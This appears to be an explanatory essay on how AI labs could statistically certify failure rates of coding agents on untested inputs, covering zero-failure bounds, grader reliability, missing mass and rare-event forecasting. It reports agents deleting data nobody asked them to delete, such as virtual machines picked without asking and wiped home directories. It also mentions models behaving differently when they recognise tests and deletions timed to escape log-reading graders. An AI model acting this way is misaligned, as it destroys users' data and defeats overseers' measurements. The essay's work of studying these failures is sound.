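# What a frontier AI lab could honestly certify about behavior on inputs it never tested

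## What a certificate about untested inputs has to say

Companies that develop large AI models test them on a finite set of inputs before release and publish the results, usually in a document called a system card. After release, the model receives instructions, files and web pages that no tester tried, and customers, regulators and insurers also care how it behaves on those. A certificate about untested inputs is a signed claim about that behavior. The signer names a failure, gives either a limit on how often it will occur or a judgment that it is unlikely, and states the conditions and assumptions under which they stand by the claim.

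The system card is the closest thing to a certificate about untested inputs that frontier labs (the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) publish today. It mixes test scores, estimated rates and statements of judgment. Philosophers and software engineers have long asked what can justify a claim about untested cases. The question is harder for language models because their output is partly random and no engineer wrote the rules they follow.

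### Models, agents and the size of the input space

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To write an answer, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the step as

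y_ℓ ~ p( · | x, y_1, …, y_(ℓ−1)),

where x is the input and y_ℓ is the ℓ-th token of the answer. Because of the random draw, the same input can lead to different answers on different occasions, and a harmful answer may turn up on the thousandth try and not before. Each draw also depends on all the text that precedes it, so one changed word near the beginning can alter everything after it.

An agent is a language model with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to list a folder or run a program. Software runs the command and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The input space, meaning everything that could reach the system, therefore includes long conversations, files, web pages and whatever the tools return, as well as the sentence the user typed.

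No test set can cover every possible input. GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters and tiny by present standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. There are 50,257^10, or about 10^47, possible sequences of ten tokens, which is the length of a short sentence. A lab testing a billion sequences every second would need about 3 × 10^30 years to try them all. Most of the sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in a billion billion made sense, about 10^29 would remain. A coding agent reads many thousands of tokens in a run, which allows far more sequences.

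The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same argument about a much smaller space. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. A feasible sample might miss whole classes of critical multiplications. His remark that testing can be used to reveal bugs "but never to show their absence" follows from this calculation. He concluded that anyone who wants to establish correctness has to look inside the mechanism. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, he went further and wanted the proof to depend on the program text alone.

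*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes exceptions where testing does establish correctness. One is when there are few enough inputs to try them all. Another is when someone can prove that the inputs fall into classes, such that a program that is right for one member of a class is right for every other. One test per class is then enough. Such a proof is sometimes possible for ordinary software, but it is hard to get for a language model, because two requests that a person would put in the same class are still different token sequences, with different probabilities for every token that follows.

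### The running example

Suppose a coding agent does 10 million runs a day, where a run is one complete use of the system from the first instruction to the last action. The lab wants to certify that the expected number of unrequested deletions, in which the agent deletes data nobody asked it to delete, is below one a year. The agent does 3.65 billion runs a year, so the rate of unrequested deletions has to stay below 1 / 3,650,000,000, or about 2.7 × 10^-10 per run.

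Even a failure rate of one in a billion would miss the target, with three or four expected deletions a year. Meeting the target would not rule out deletions, because "expected" refers to an average. If runs fail independently and the rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of a year without any deletion is about 37 percent.

The agent is invented, but developers know the failure well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can lead to a command that destroys data. OpenAI had found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the work, so it trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

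A later case reached the same result by a different route. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes an internal run in which a user had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find machines with those names where it looked. It picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone.

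### The parts of a certificate

The virtual machines are an easy case to grade, since the user had named other machines. Many runs are less clear, such as when a user asks for more disk space and the agent empties a cache that takes a day to rebuild, or when the agent overwrites a file but leaves a backup. The certificate has to define the event precisely enough that a grader, whether a person, a program or another model, can decide such runs the same way each time. OpenAI's internal monitor rates severity, and its level 3 covers any misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as unapproved deletion from cloud storage. That definition is good enough for comparing two models. But when the bound is a few events in ten billion runs, a small change in how the grader interprets "reasonable" could change the count by more than the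 whole bound.

The certificate also has to state its operating domain, meaning the situations it applies to and their relative frequencies. For an agent, this includes its permissions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the model wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases after it was released. The model had full access to the computer and ran without a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can touch. A certificate for sandboxed use would not have covered those cases. Frequencies matter as much as the list of situations. OpenAI warned in the system card that its results on internal coding traffic do not directly measure safety outside the company, because internal and external use differ.

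The bound needs a unit, because a rate per turn and a rate per run can differ by a factor of hundreds for the same behavior. A turn is one reply, while a run of a coding agent may contain hundreds of steps. OpenAI used turns when it estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It took past conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the last turn again, and used an automatic grader to label the results.

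Confidence is a separate number from the bound. A lab may see no deletions in its tests because deletions are rare or because it was lucky. A bound with 95 percent confidence comes from a method that would set the bound too low at most one time in twenty over many repetitions. A short formula gives the number of clean runs (runs in which the grader detected no event) a lab needs for a given bound and confidence.

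The assumptions are the conditions that the bound depends on but the tests don't establish. Typical assumptions are that the grader catches every deletion and that next month's tasks resemble this month's. Finally, the certificate needs an expiry, either a date or a change that ends it. OpenAI responded to the wiped directories by steering users toward safer permission modes and adding safeguards. Even improvements like these mean that an estimate made before them describes a different system.

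Put together, a certificate for the running example might read like this:

> We are 95 percent confident that version 4 of the agent makes an unrequested deletion, as defined in Annex A, in fewer than 2.7 of every ten billion runs when the sandbox is on and tasks are distributed like those of October. We assume that the grader in Annex B misses no deletions, that the mix of tasks stays as it was in October, and that the agent acts in real use as it did in testing. The certificate expires on March 1, or earlier if we change the model, its tools or its default permissions.

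Whether anyone could have grounds for signing such a text is another matter.

### Three kinds of claim

The sample certificate contains a rate claim, which is that the event happens with at most a stated probability on a random input from a specified domain. A lab could also try to make an every-input claim, which is that the event will not happen on any input in a defined set. Or it could offer a judgment that the event is unlikely and give its reasons.

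The elicitation probability p(x) is the chance that a fixed input x produces the event when the model draws its output at random. Let D(x) be the share of runs in the operating domain that have the input x. The overall rate is the sum of D(x) · p(x) over all inputs. A rate claim puts a limit on this sum. An every-input claim means that p(x) is zero for every x in the set or, in a milder version, that no p(x) exceeds some small number. If every p(x) in the domain is zero, the overall rate is also zero. A well-supported low rate is in turn a good reason to judge the event unlikely, but neither inference works in reverse.

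A certificate could state a judgment, such as reviewers' conclusion that unrequested deletion is unlikely, based on how the lab trained the agent, the sandbox and the record of earlier versions. The reviewers may be right, and the rate may be one in a million, but at 10 million runs a day that makes ten deletions daily. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor "though absolute rates remain low", and it later called the wiped home directories extremely rare. A handful of cases contradicts neither statement, but it would be hard to reconcile with a promise of less than one expected event a year. Much of what a number adds is that events can refute it. Comparisons have the same weakness as words like "low" and "rare". OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions,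 which is useful to know but sets no upper limit on the rate for either model.

An agent can have a low failure rate and still fail every time on certain inputs. In September 2026, SC Media UK published a report headlined *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is an entry in a Windows folder that leads to another folder, so a program that empties the first may also empty the second. Suppose the agent in the running example always fails on one unusual arrangement of junctions, never fails otherwise, and meets that arrangement in one run out of ten billion. Its failure rate is 10^-10, well within the target, but the every-input claim is false, and anyone who knows the arrangement can trigger a deletion at will. If a large customer whose folders have that arrangement then signs up and raises its share to one run in a million, the agent would make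 ten unrequested deletions a day without any change to the model's weights.

Dijkstra's example of a multiplier circuit shows why one would want a claim that covers every input. The circuit performs only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its lifetime, but engineers do not know which ones will come up, so they require all of them to be correct. A rate claim depends instead on knowledge of the operating domain, and is only as reliable as that knowledge.

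### Why test results are never enough by themselves

David Hume posed the general problem in 1748, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. Bread had nourished him before, and he asked why he should expect the same of the next loaf. He argued that all conclusions from experience suppose that the future will resemble the past. Logic cannot prove this supposition, since a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and any argument from experience already assumes it. Hume thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but he wanted to know what the inference rests on.

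If a lab knows a model only from its inputs and outputs, test results alone can't establish how the model behaves on untested inputs. Suppose an agent restores lost files in all 1,000 test cases. A table that stores the 1,000 answers would get the same score but could not restore any file outside the test. Or suppose an agent makes no unrequested deletions in a million test runs. A program that checks each input against a list of the test inputs, then sends matches to a careful component and everything else to a reckless one, could have the same record. The chance of an unrequested deletion on each untested input could be any number from 0 to 1 without changing the test results, so infinitely many rules fit them.

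Nobody believes that current models are lookup tables. The good reasons for rejecting that idea come from knowledge of how labs build and train models, or from theories about what training tends to produce, rather than from the test score.

Tests can still support some claims about untested inputs. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* describes a family of replies to Hume that try to prove only that the next loaf of bread will probably nourish. Random sampling offers a similar argument for software. Testers first fix the program, however strange its rule, and only then draw the test inputs at random from the operating domain. If the program fails on a sizable share of that domain, a large enough test will very probably contain a failure. This follows mathematically, without assuming that similar inputs lead to similar behavior. The program with the list passes only because it had the list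 before the test began, which drawing the inputs afterward prevents.

The assumptions are now about the sampling, though: that the sample was random, that tomorrow's runs will come from the same domain, and that nothing in a test run reveals it as a test. A model that recognizes tests could behave differently on them even without a list of the test inputs. The assumption about tomorrow's runs also raises Hume's question of whether the future will resemble the past. Proofs depend on assumptions too. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a proof establishes only that a program conforms to its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. The specification may rest on a false assumption, such as that no other program is writing to the same file. That assumption could easily be false for an agent that works in the same folder as its user.

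### What honesty requires

Every claim about untested inputs rests on some assumption, so an honest certificate must state that assumption, and the signer must have grounds for it. Stating the assumption is the easier part, and OpenAI did so when it warned against reading its internal results as a measure of external safety.

Grounds are evidence that bears on the assumption itself. To estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves in coding work, OpenAI replayed past internal tasks with a second model that imitated the tools' responses. The estimate assumes that these imitations are realistic. To check this, OpenAI showed a judge model the real run next to the simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated run 42 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it could not tell them apart. This result provides grounds for the assumption, but they are incomplete, because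 the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol itself and might have missed differences that a better judge would have found. More test runs of the same kind would not have provided grounds for it, because they would share whatever was unrealistic about the earlier ones.

An honest certificate can still turn out to be false, and a lab that signs many at 95 percent confidence should expect a few to fail. But the lab cannot honestly leave its doubts about the assumptions out of the calculation. Suppose the tests, taken at face value, put the coding agent's deletion rate well under the target, but the signer sees a 1 percent chance that the agent acts differently in real use, and would guess a rate of one deletion in a million runs if it does. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 10^-6, or 10^-8, to the rate the signer should expect. This is about 37 times the target, however many clean test runs the lab has collected.

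## Bounding a failure rate from runs without failures

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a long record of runs without failures. Suppose the lab in the running example draws 100,000 tasks at random from the operating domain, has the agent do each once, and the grader finds no unrequested deletions. The lab can rule out high failure rates, because an agent that fails once in a thousand runs would almost certainly have failed at least once in the test. It can't conclude that unrequested deletions never happen, because an agent that makes one in a million runs would pass this test nine times out of ten.

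### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of the event in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, and it reaches 5 percent when

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, the solution is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing n runs without a failure, so the lab can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

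The lab does not need to know which inputs are dangerous. Each run draws both an input and an output at random, so p is the overall failure rate across the operating domain. The bound is the same whether failures are concentrated on a few inputs or spread over many.

Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from endoscopic operations, provided they had more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives a limit of 10 percent and the exact formula gives 9.5 percent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, reports that regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. It also warns that the result can make a side effect seem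 more frequent than it is.

The same warning applies to the coding agent, whose limit after 100,000 clean runs is 3 in 100,000. At 10 million runs a day, that limit is consistent with up to 300 deletions a day. A perfect agent would get the same limit from the same test, so the 300 is not a forecast. To bring the limit down to one expected deletion a year, the lab needs about 11 billion clean runs (3 × 3.65 billion), as many as all its customers make in three years. At ten cents a run, the test would cost 1.1 billion dollars.

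### When the grader finds deletions

In a test of that size, the grader may well find a deletion or two. The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the calculation to this case. If the grader finds k events in n runs, the upper limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer events has dropped to 5 percent:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs contain the event. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains.

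| Deletions found | Upper limit on the rate | Deletions a day not ruled out by 100,000 runs | Runs needed for the one-a-year target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300 | 10.9 billion |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 474 | 17.3 billion |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630 | 23.0 billion |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 1,051 | 38.4 billion |

Clopper-Pearson intervals often have a lower limit too, with half of the 5 percent assigned to each side. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-sided form. At 95 percent confidence, it gives an upper limit of 3.7/n after a test without failures, instead of 3/n, so anyone comparing two certificates has to check which form each lab used. If the grader finds one deletion in 100,000 runs, the two-sided interval runs from about 2.5 to 557 deletions a day.

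Nazeri and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and sample many answers to it. Their interval therefore bounds the elicitation probability p(x) of that one input, and even a billion samples would not bound the rate on any other input. In their example, they found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens, and a certificate has to fix it along with the agent's permissions.

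### The chance of a clean day

A customer may care less about a limit on p than about whether tomorrow will pass without a deletion. Bayesian statistics can answer this directly. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what someone believes about p before the test, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, the updated distribution has the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the chance that the next m runs are also clean is

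∫ (from 0 to 1) (1 − p)^m · (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 100,000 test runs without a deletion, the agent has about a 1 percent chance of completing the day's 10 million runs without one. The average rate under the updated distribution is about one in 100,000, or 100 deletions a day. If the lab were certain of that rate, a day without deletions would be practically impossible. The chance is as high as 1 percent because the true rate may be much lower than the test could show.

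When m equals n, the formula gives one half, so an agent that has run for a year without a failure has an even chance of running another year without one. For a 95 percent chance, it would need 19 years without a failure, or 69 billion runs.

Before seeing any tests, someone who held the uniform prior would expect the agent to delete data in half of all runs, so the prior is less neutral than it looks. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates close to 0 and close to 1. It gives a 10 percent chance of a clean day, compared with 1 percent under the uniform prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends a prior that represents what people actually know. A lab may have good reasons to expect a low rate, and could even give some probability to a rate of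 exactly zero, but the signer must then justify the prior as well as the test.

### The 1993 papers on life-critical software

Long before language models, aviation rules called for fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even this rate implies about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also made the uniform-prior calculation with hours in place of runs. Testers with no other knowledge of a program must watch it run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, before they can give it an even chance of running another billion hours without failing.

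A strong prior can shorten the test, but most of the confidence in the result then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who sees a program run for only 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of surviving a million hours. They asked what that person must have believed before the test. In one of their solutions, the person already put the chance at 46 percent.

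In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined a requirement that the chance of failure in a ten-hour mission be at most 10^-9. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10^10 hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

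Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug removals. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last of them would take 340,000 years to find.

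The other way is to combine programs that rarely fail together. The coding agent could be paired with a monitor that checks each command before it runs. If the agent attempts an unrequested deletion in one run out of 100,000, and the monitor independently misses one attempt in 100,000, the combined rate is 10^-10, which meets the target. The calculation depends on that independence. Butler and Finelli point to an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave 27 versions of a program a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. A monitor built on the same model as the agent could easily share its mistakes. To show that joint failures are rare enough, the lab would need as many runs as it would to test the combined system directly.

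AI labs have an advantage over aircraft engineers. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a month, and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, the test would take 16 days. A lab can also run thousands of copies of its agent at once, so money limits its 11 billion runs more than time does. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although others had credited them with one. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. In their view, this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the test equipment and the grader are trustworthy.

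### What breaks the bound

The 3/n rule requires independent runs. Suppose the 100,000 test runs came from 1,000 customers' projects, with 100 runs in each, and whether the agent deletes anything depends only on the project. The other 99 runs in each project add no information, so the effective n is 1,000, and the limit rises from 300 deletions a day to 30,000. In less extreme cases, statisticians divide n by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the number of runs per group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group resemble each other. Even a ρ of 0.1 would reduce the 100,000 runs to about 9,200 and raise the limit to about 3,300 deletions a day. A lab that has seen no failures has no data from which to estimate ρ, so drawing every run separately from the whole domain is safer.

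Experts often write test tasks by hand, and a good expert finds failures faster than random sampling would. But a clean result on hand-picked tasks bounds the failure rate only for the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose the experts included no task on a network drive, and 0.1 percent of real runs involve one. The agent could fail on all of those runs, causing 10,000 deletions a day, and still have a perfect test score. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Replaying a random sample of past tasks, as OpenAI does, avoids hand-picking, but customers' tasks can change after the test.

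A lab can also invalidate the bound by repeating the test until the agent passes. An agent with a true failure rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 100,000 runs. Suppose the lab sees a failure, rewrites an instruction in a way that doesn't change the failure rate, and tests again. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one test without failures is 40 percent. If the lab reports only that test, it can't justify claiming 95 percent confidence.

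Extending a test in good faith causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the lab plans 10.9 billion runs, extends the test to 17.3 billion if it finds one deletion, and to 23 billion if it finds two. Each number is correct if the lab chose it in advance, but with three chances to pass, an agent exactly at the limit passes 9.4 percent of the time instead of 5. The lab can avoid this by fixing the number of runs beforehand or by using a stricter confidence level at each look. If it changes the agent in response to a failure, the count has to start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a bad fix can introduce new failures at any frequency, and that only a long period without failures afterward can show that it didn't.

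The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader catches only a share s of the deletions, it detects them at a rate of s · p. A clean test limits s · p to 3/n, so the limit on p itself is

3/(s · n).

If the grader catches only half of all deletions, the limit after 100,000 clean runs doubles to 600 a day, and the number of runs needed for the target doubles to 22 billion. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Nazeri and colleagues assume a trusted grader, which they call a safety oracle.

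The lab can measure s by planting deletions in recorded runs. If the grader catches all 50 planted deletions, the formula for clean runs gives a miss rate below 5.8 percent with 95 percent confidence, so s is above 94 percent. The certificate then relies on two bounds that each have a 5 percent chance of error, which lowers its guaranteed confidence to 90 percent unless the lab sets a higher confidence level for each. The planted deletions also have to resemble real ones. If the agent starts a script that deletes files an hour after the run ends, a grader that reads only the run's log will always miss the deletion. For such deletions s is zero, and no number of clean runs can bound their rate.

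A grader that wrongly flags one run in a million would produce about 11,000 false alarms over the 10.9 billion test runs. Someone has to review each flagged run, and if a reviewer mistakes the only real deletion for a false alarm, the test will appear to have had no failures.

### Missing mass

The network drives in the hand-picked test raise a further question, which is how much of the operating domain a test has left out. Suppose the lab sorts runs into kinds, for example by operating system, type of storage and type of task. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that did not appear in the sample, or in other words the chance that the next run will be of a kind never yet seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives this definition along with the usual estimate, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

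estimated missing mass = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n.

This works because a run removed from the sample is a random draw, like any future run. Its kind is missing from the remaining runs only if that kind occurred exactly once in the sample. The share of runs whose kind occurred exactly once therefore estimates the chance that a new run will be of a new kind. If 1,200 kinds appear exactly once among the lab's 100,000 runs, the estimate is 1.2 percent. The agent would then face about 120,000 runs a day of kinds that nobody had tested.

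The estimate is accurate for shares of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case average squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, so the typical error for 100,000 runs is at most about a quarter of a percentage point. The estimate is not useful near 2.7 × 10^-10, because it is zero whenever no kind appears exactly once, even though the true missing mass may be far above the target. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the missing mass can have a small relative error for every distribution.

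Software testers use the estimate in fuzzing, where a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared this to ecologists sampling insects in a rain forest, with each path an input can take through the program as a species. He ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gave an estimated chance of 7 × 10^-6 that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours the number of such paths had fallen to 95 and the estimate to 8 × 10^-7. The fuzzer had found no crashes. A crashing input would have counted as a new species, so Böhme could use the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, also distinguish the chance of finding a new bug from the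 chance of finding anything new.

The 3/n rule would have given a much lower limit for crashes after 12 hours, about 5 × 10^-8. The inputs included all 447 of the paths that occurred once, and none of them crashed, which is evidence about rare paths. A lab with random, independent runs and a reliable grader therefore doesn't need the missing mass to bound its failure rate. Estimating the missing mass is useful when the lab doubts one of those conditions, because it indicates how many runs involve kinds of tasks on which nobody has checked the grader, and how much could go wrong if customers moved toward unfamiliar tasks.

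Fuzzing violates the conditions because the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths, so they are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Böhme found that the estimates worked reasonably well anyway, but *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work in which existing methods significantly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs. Böhme also noted that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

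For a language model, the hardest step is deciding what counts as a kind. The missing mass is zero if all coding tasks are one kind, but close to 100 percent if two runs are of the same kind only when their texts are identical, because almost every long run is then new. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces kinds with distances, so that a new input counts as missing if it lies farther than some radius from every input in the sample. The lab then has to choose the radius and the measure of distance. Under any of these definitions, the estimate is informative about failures only if inputs that the lab groups together tend to fail together. This can't be taken for granted. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite evidence that small changes in the wording or format of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying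 5 to 20 percent of the time.

### A proposed certificate for regulators

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate that regulators could require before an AI system goes on sale. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require risk to be acceptable without setting a numerical limit. In the first of two stages, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain, ε, which describes the variations in input that the system must handle. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit because both reflect how much risk a society will accept, which engineers can't calculate. In the second stage, the developer tests the system and obtains the certificate only if an upper bound on the system's failure rate is no higher than δ. A material change to the system or its use requires a new test.

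The tests come from two existing tools for classifiers, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes a correctly classified input, makes many random variations of it within ε, and records the classifier's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each one. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often a variation would push that confidence over a threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of bounded quantities. The certificate therefore bounds the chance that a random variation of a correctly classified input will cause an error.

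The tool can use the fitted curve to estimate the rate of errors rarer than any it observed, but only if the scores follow that curve. Levy and Perl report that for language models given random typing errors, the scores often fail the test for a normal distribution, and that no formal certificate is then possible. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of exact counts. That is accurate enough for a failure rate of 5 percent, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of 10^-9.

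Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system and a δ of 10^-9 per hour, but they report no measured failure rates. They write that the developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, but they don't give the number. For a margin of 10^-9 at 99 percent confidence, it is ln(100) / (2 × 10^-18), or about 2.3 × 10^18 samples. With the formula for runs without failures, 4.6 billion samples are enough to reach the same limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative. A regulator who adopted their first stage would do better to pair it with the simpler formula.

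The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or any input outside ε, and it becomes invalid if real conditions drift from the test conditions. For the braking system, Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects conditions outside the domain, such as extreme weather, and triggers a fallback maneuver. A coding agent could stop and ask the user instead, but its monitor would have to detect an unfamiliar folder structure before the agent deleted anything in it.

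## Estimating failures too rare to show up in testing

A lab that only counts failures needs about 11 billion clean runs to support the target of one deletion a year. But counting ignores the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose, which also show how likely a deletion was, even in a clean run. Researchers have used these probabilities to extrapolate from the riskiest inputs in a test, to correct samples drawn from a deliberately altered model, and to add up the chances of failures found by a search. Each approach can handle failures far rarer than one in the number of tests, but its result either depends on an extra assumption or is too weak for a certificate.

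Both the task an agent receives and what it does with that task are random. The overall failure rate accounts for both by summing D(x) · p(x) over all inputs, where D(x) is the probability of receiving input x and the elicitation probability p(x) is the probability that the agent fails on that input.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Suppose the agent completes two tasks without deleting anything. On one of them it would delete data in one attempt out of 10,000, and on the other in one out of a trillion. These chances, called elicitation probabilities, differ by a factor of 100 million, but a count of failures treats the two tasks alike. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, used such differences to predict the highest elicitation probabilities in a much larger set of queries.

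They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million and −2.44 for one in 100,000. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. If the scores are of the type named after Emil Gumbel, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

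log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries have higher scores. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Then

log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints log n − b in the last formula, which doesn't follow from the step before it. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, calculate Q(n) for a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

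Suppose the lab in the running example knows p(x) for 1,000 randomly drawn tasks. On the fitted line, p(x) is at least one in a million for the riskiest 1 percent of tasks and at least one in 100,000 for the riskiest 0.1 percent. This gives a = −12.6 and b = −37.8. For a day's 10 million tasks, Q(n) is −1.71, so the riskiest task of the day should have an elicitation probability of about 0.4 percent. If the line holds, the riskiest 1 percent of tasks would together cause about 0.6 deletions a day, or more than 200 a year. A test that ran each of the 1,000 tasks once would almost certainly have found no deletions. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the threshold for the riskiest 0.1 percent were 6 in a million instead of 10 in a million, the forecast for the riskiest task would fall from 0.4 to 0.1 percent.

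To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, all intended to draw out harmful information. They measured elicitation probabilities for four Claude models, then used a small subset of the queries to predict the highest probability in a larger subset. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of settings, with as few as 100 test queries, that share was 72 percent. A simpler baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated the highest probability 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

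That is a clear improvement, but these forecasts were too low one time in three, and a 95 percent upper bound should be too low at most one time in twenty. Jones and colleagues say the method still needs uncertainty estimates, among other things. Without them, a lab could report the forecast in a certificate as a best guess but not as a bound.

They also calculated the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets a single answer:

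1 − (1 − p(x_1)) · (1 − p(x_2)) · … · (1 − p(x_n)).

This chance can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability, because many small risks add up. A lab that looked only for its worst inputs would miss this.

In most of the experiments, the event was the model writing one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword in it. Calculating the probability of a given text takes little compute, because the model assigns probabilities to all the text's tokens in a single pass. But harmful information can be worded in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test, drawing 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looking for the keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that developers give a model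 before users arrive, and predicted how strongly the worst instructions would push it toward power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because both sets were random subsets of one collection. Jones and colleagues suggest using past traffic or a small beta test to make it roughly true in practice, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. For the coding agent, one large new customer with unusual folders could make the forecast wrong.

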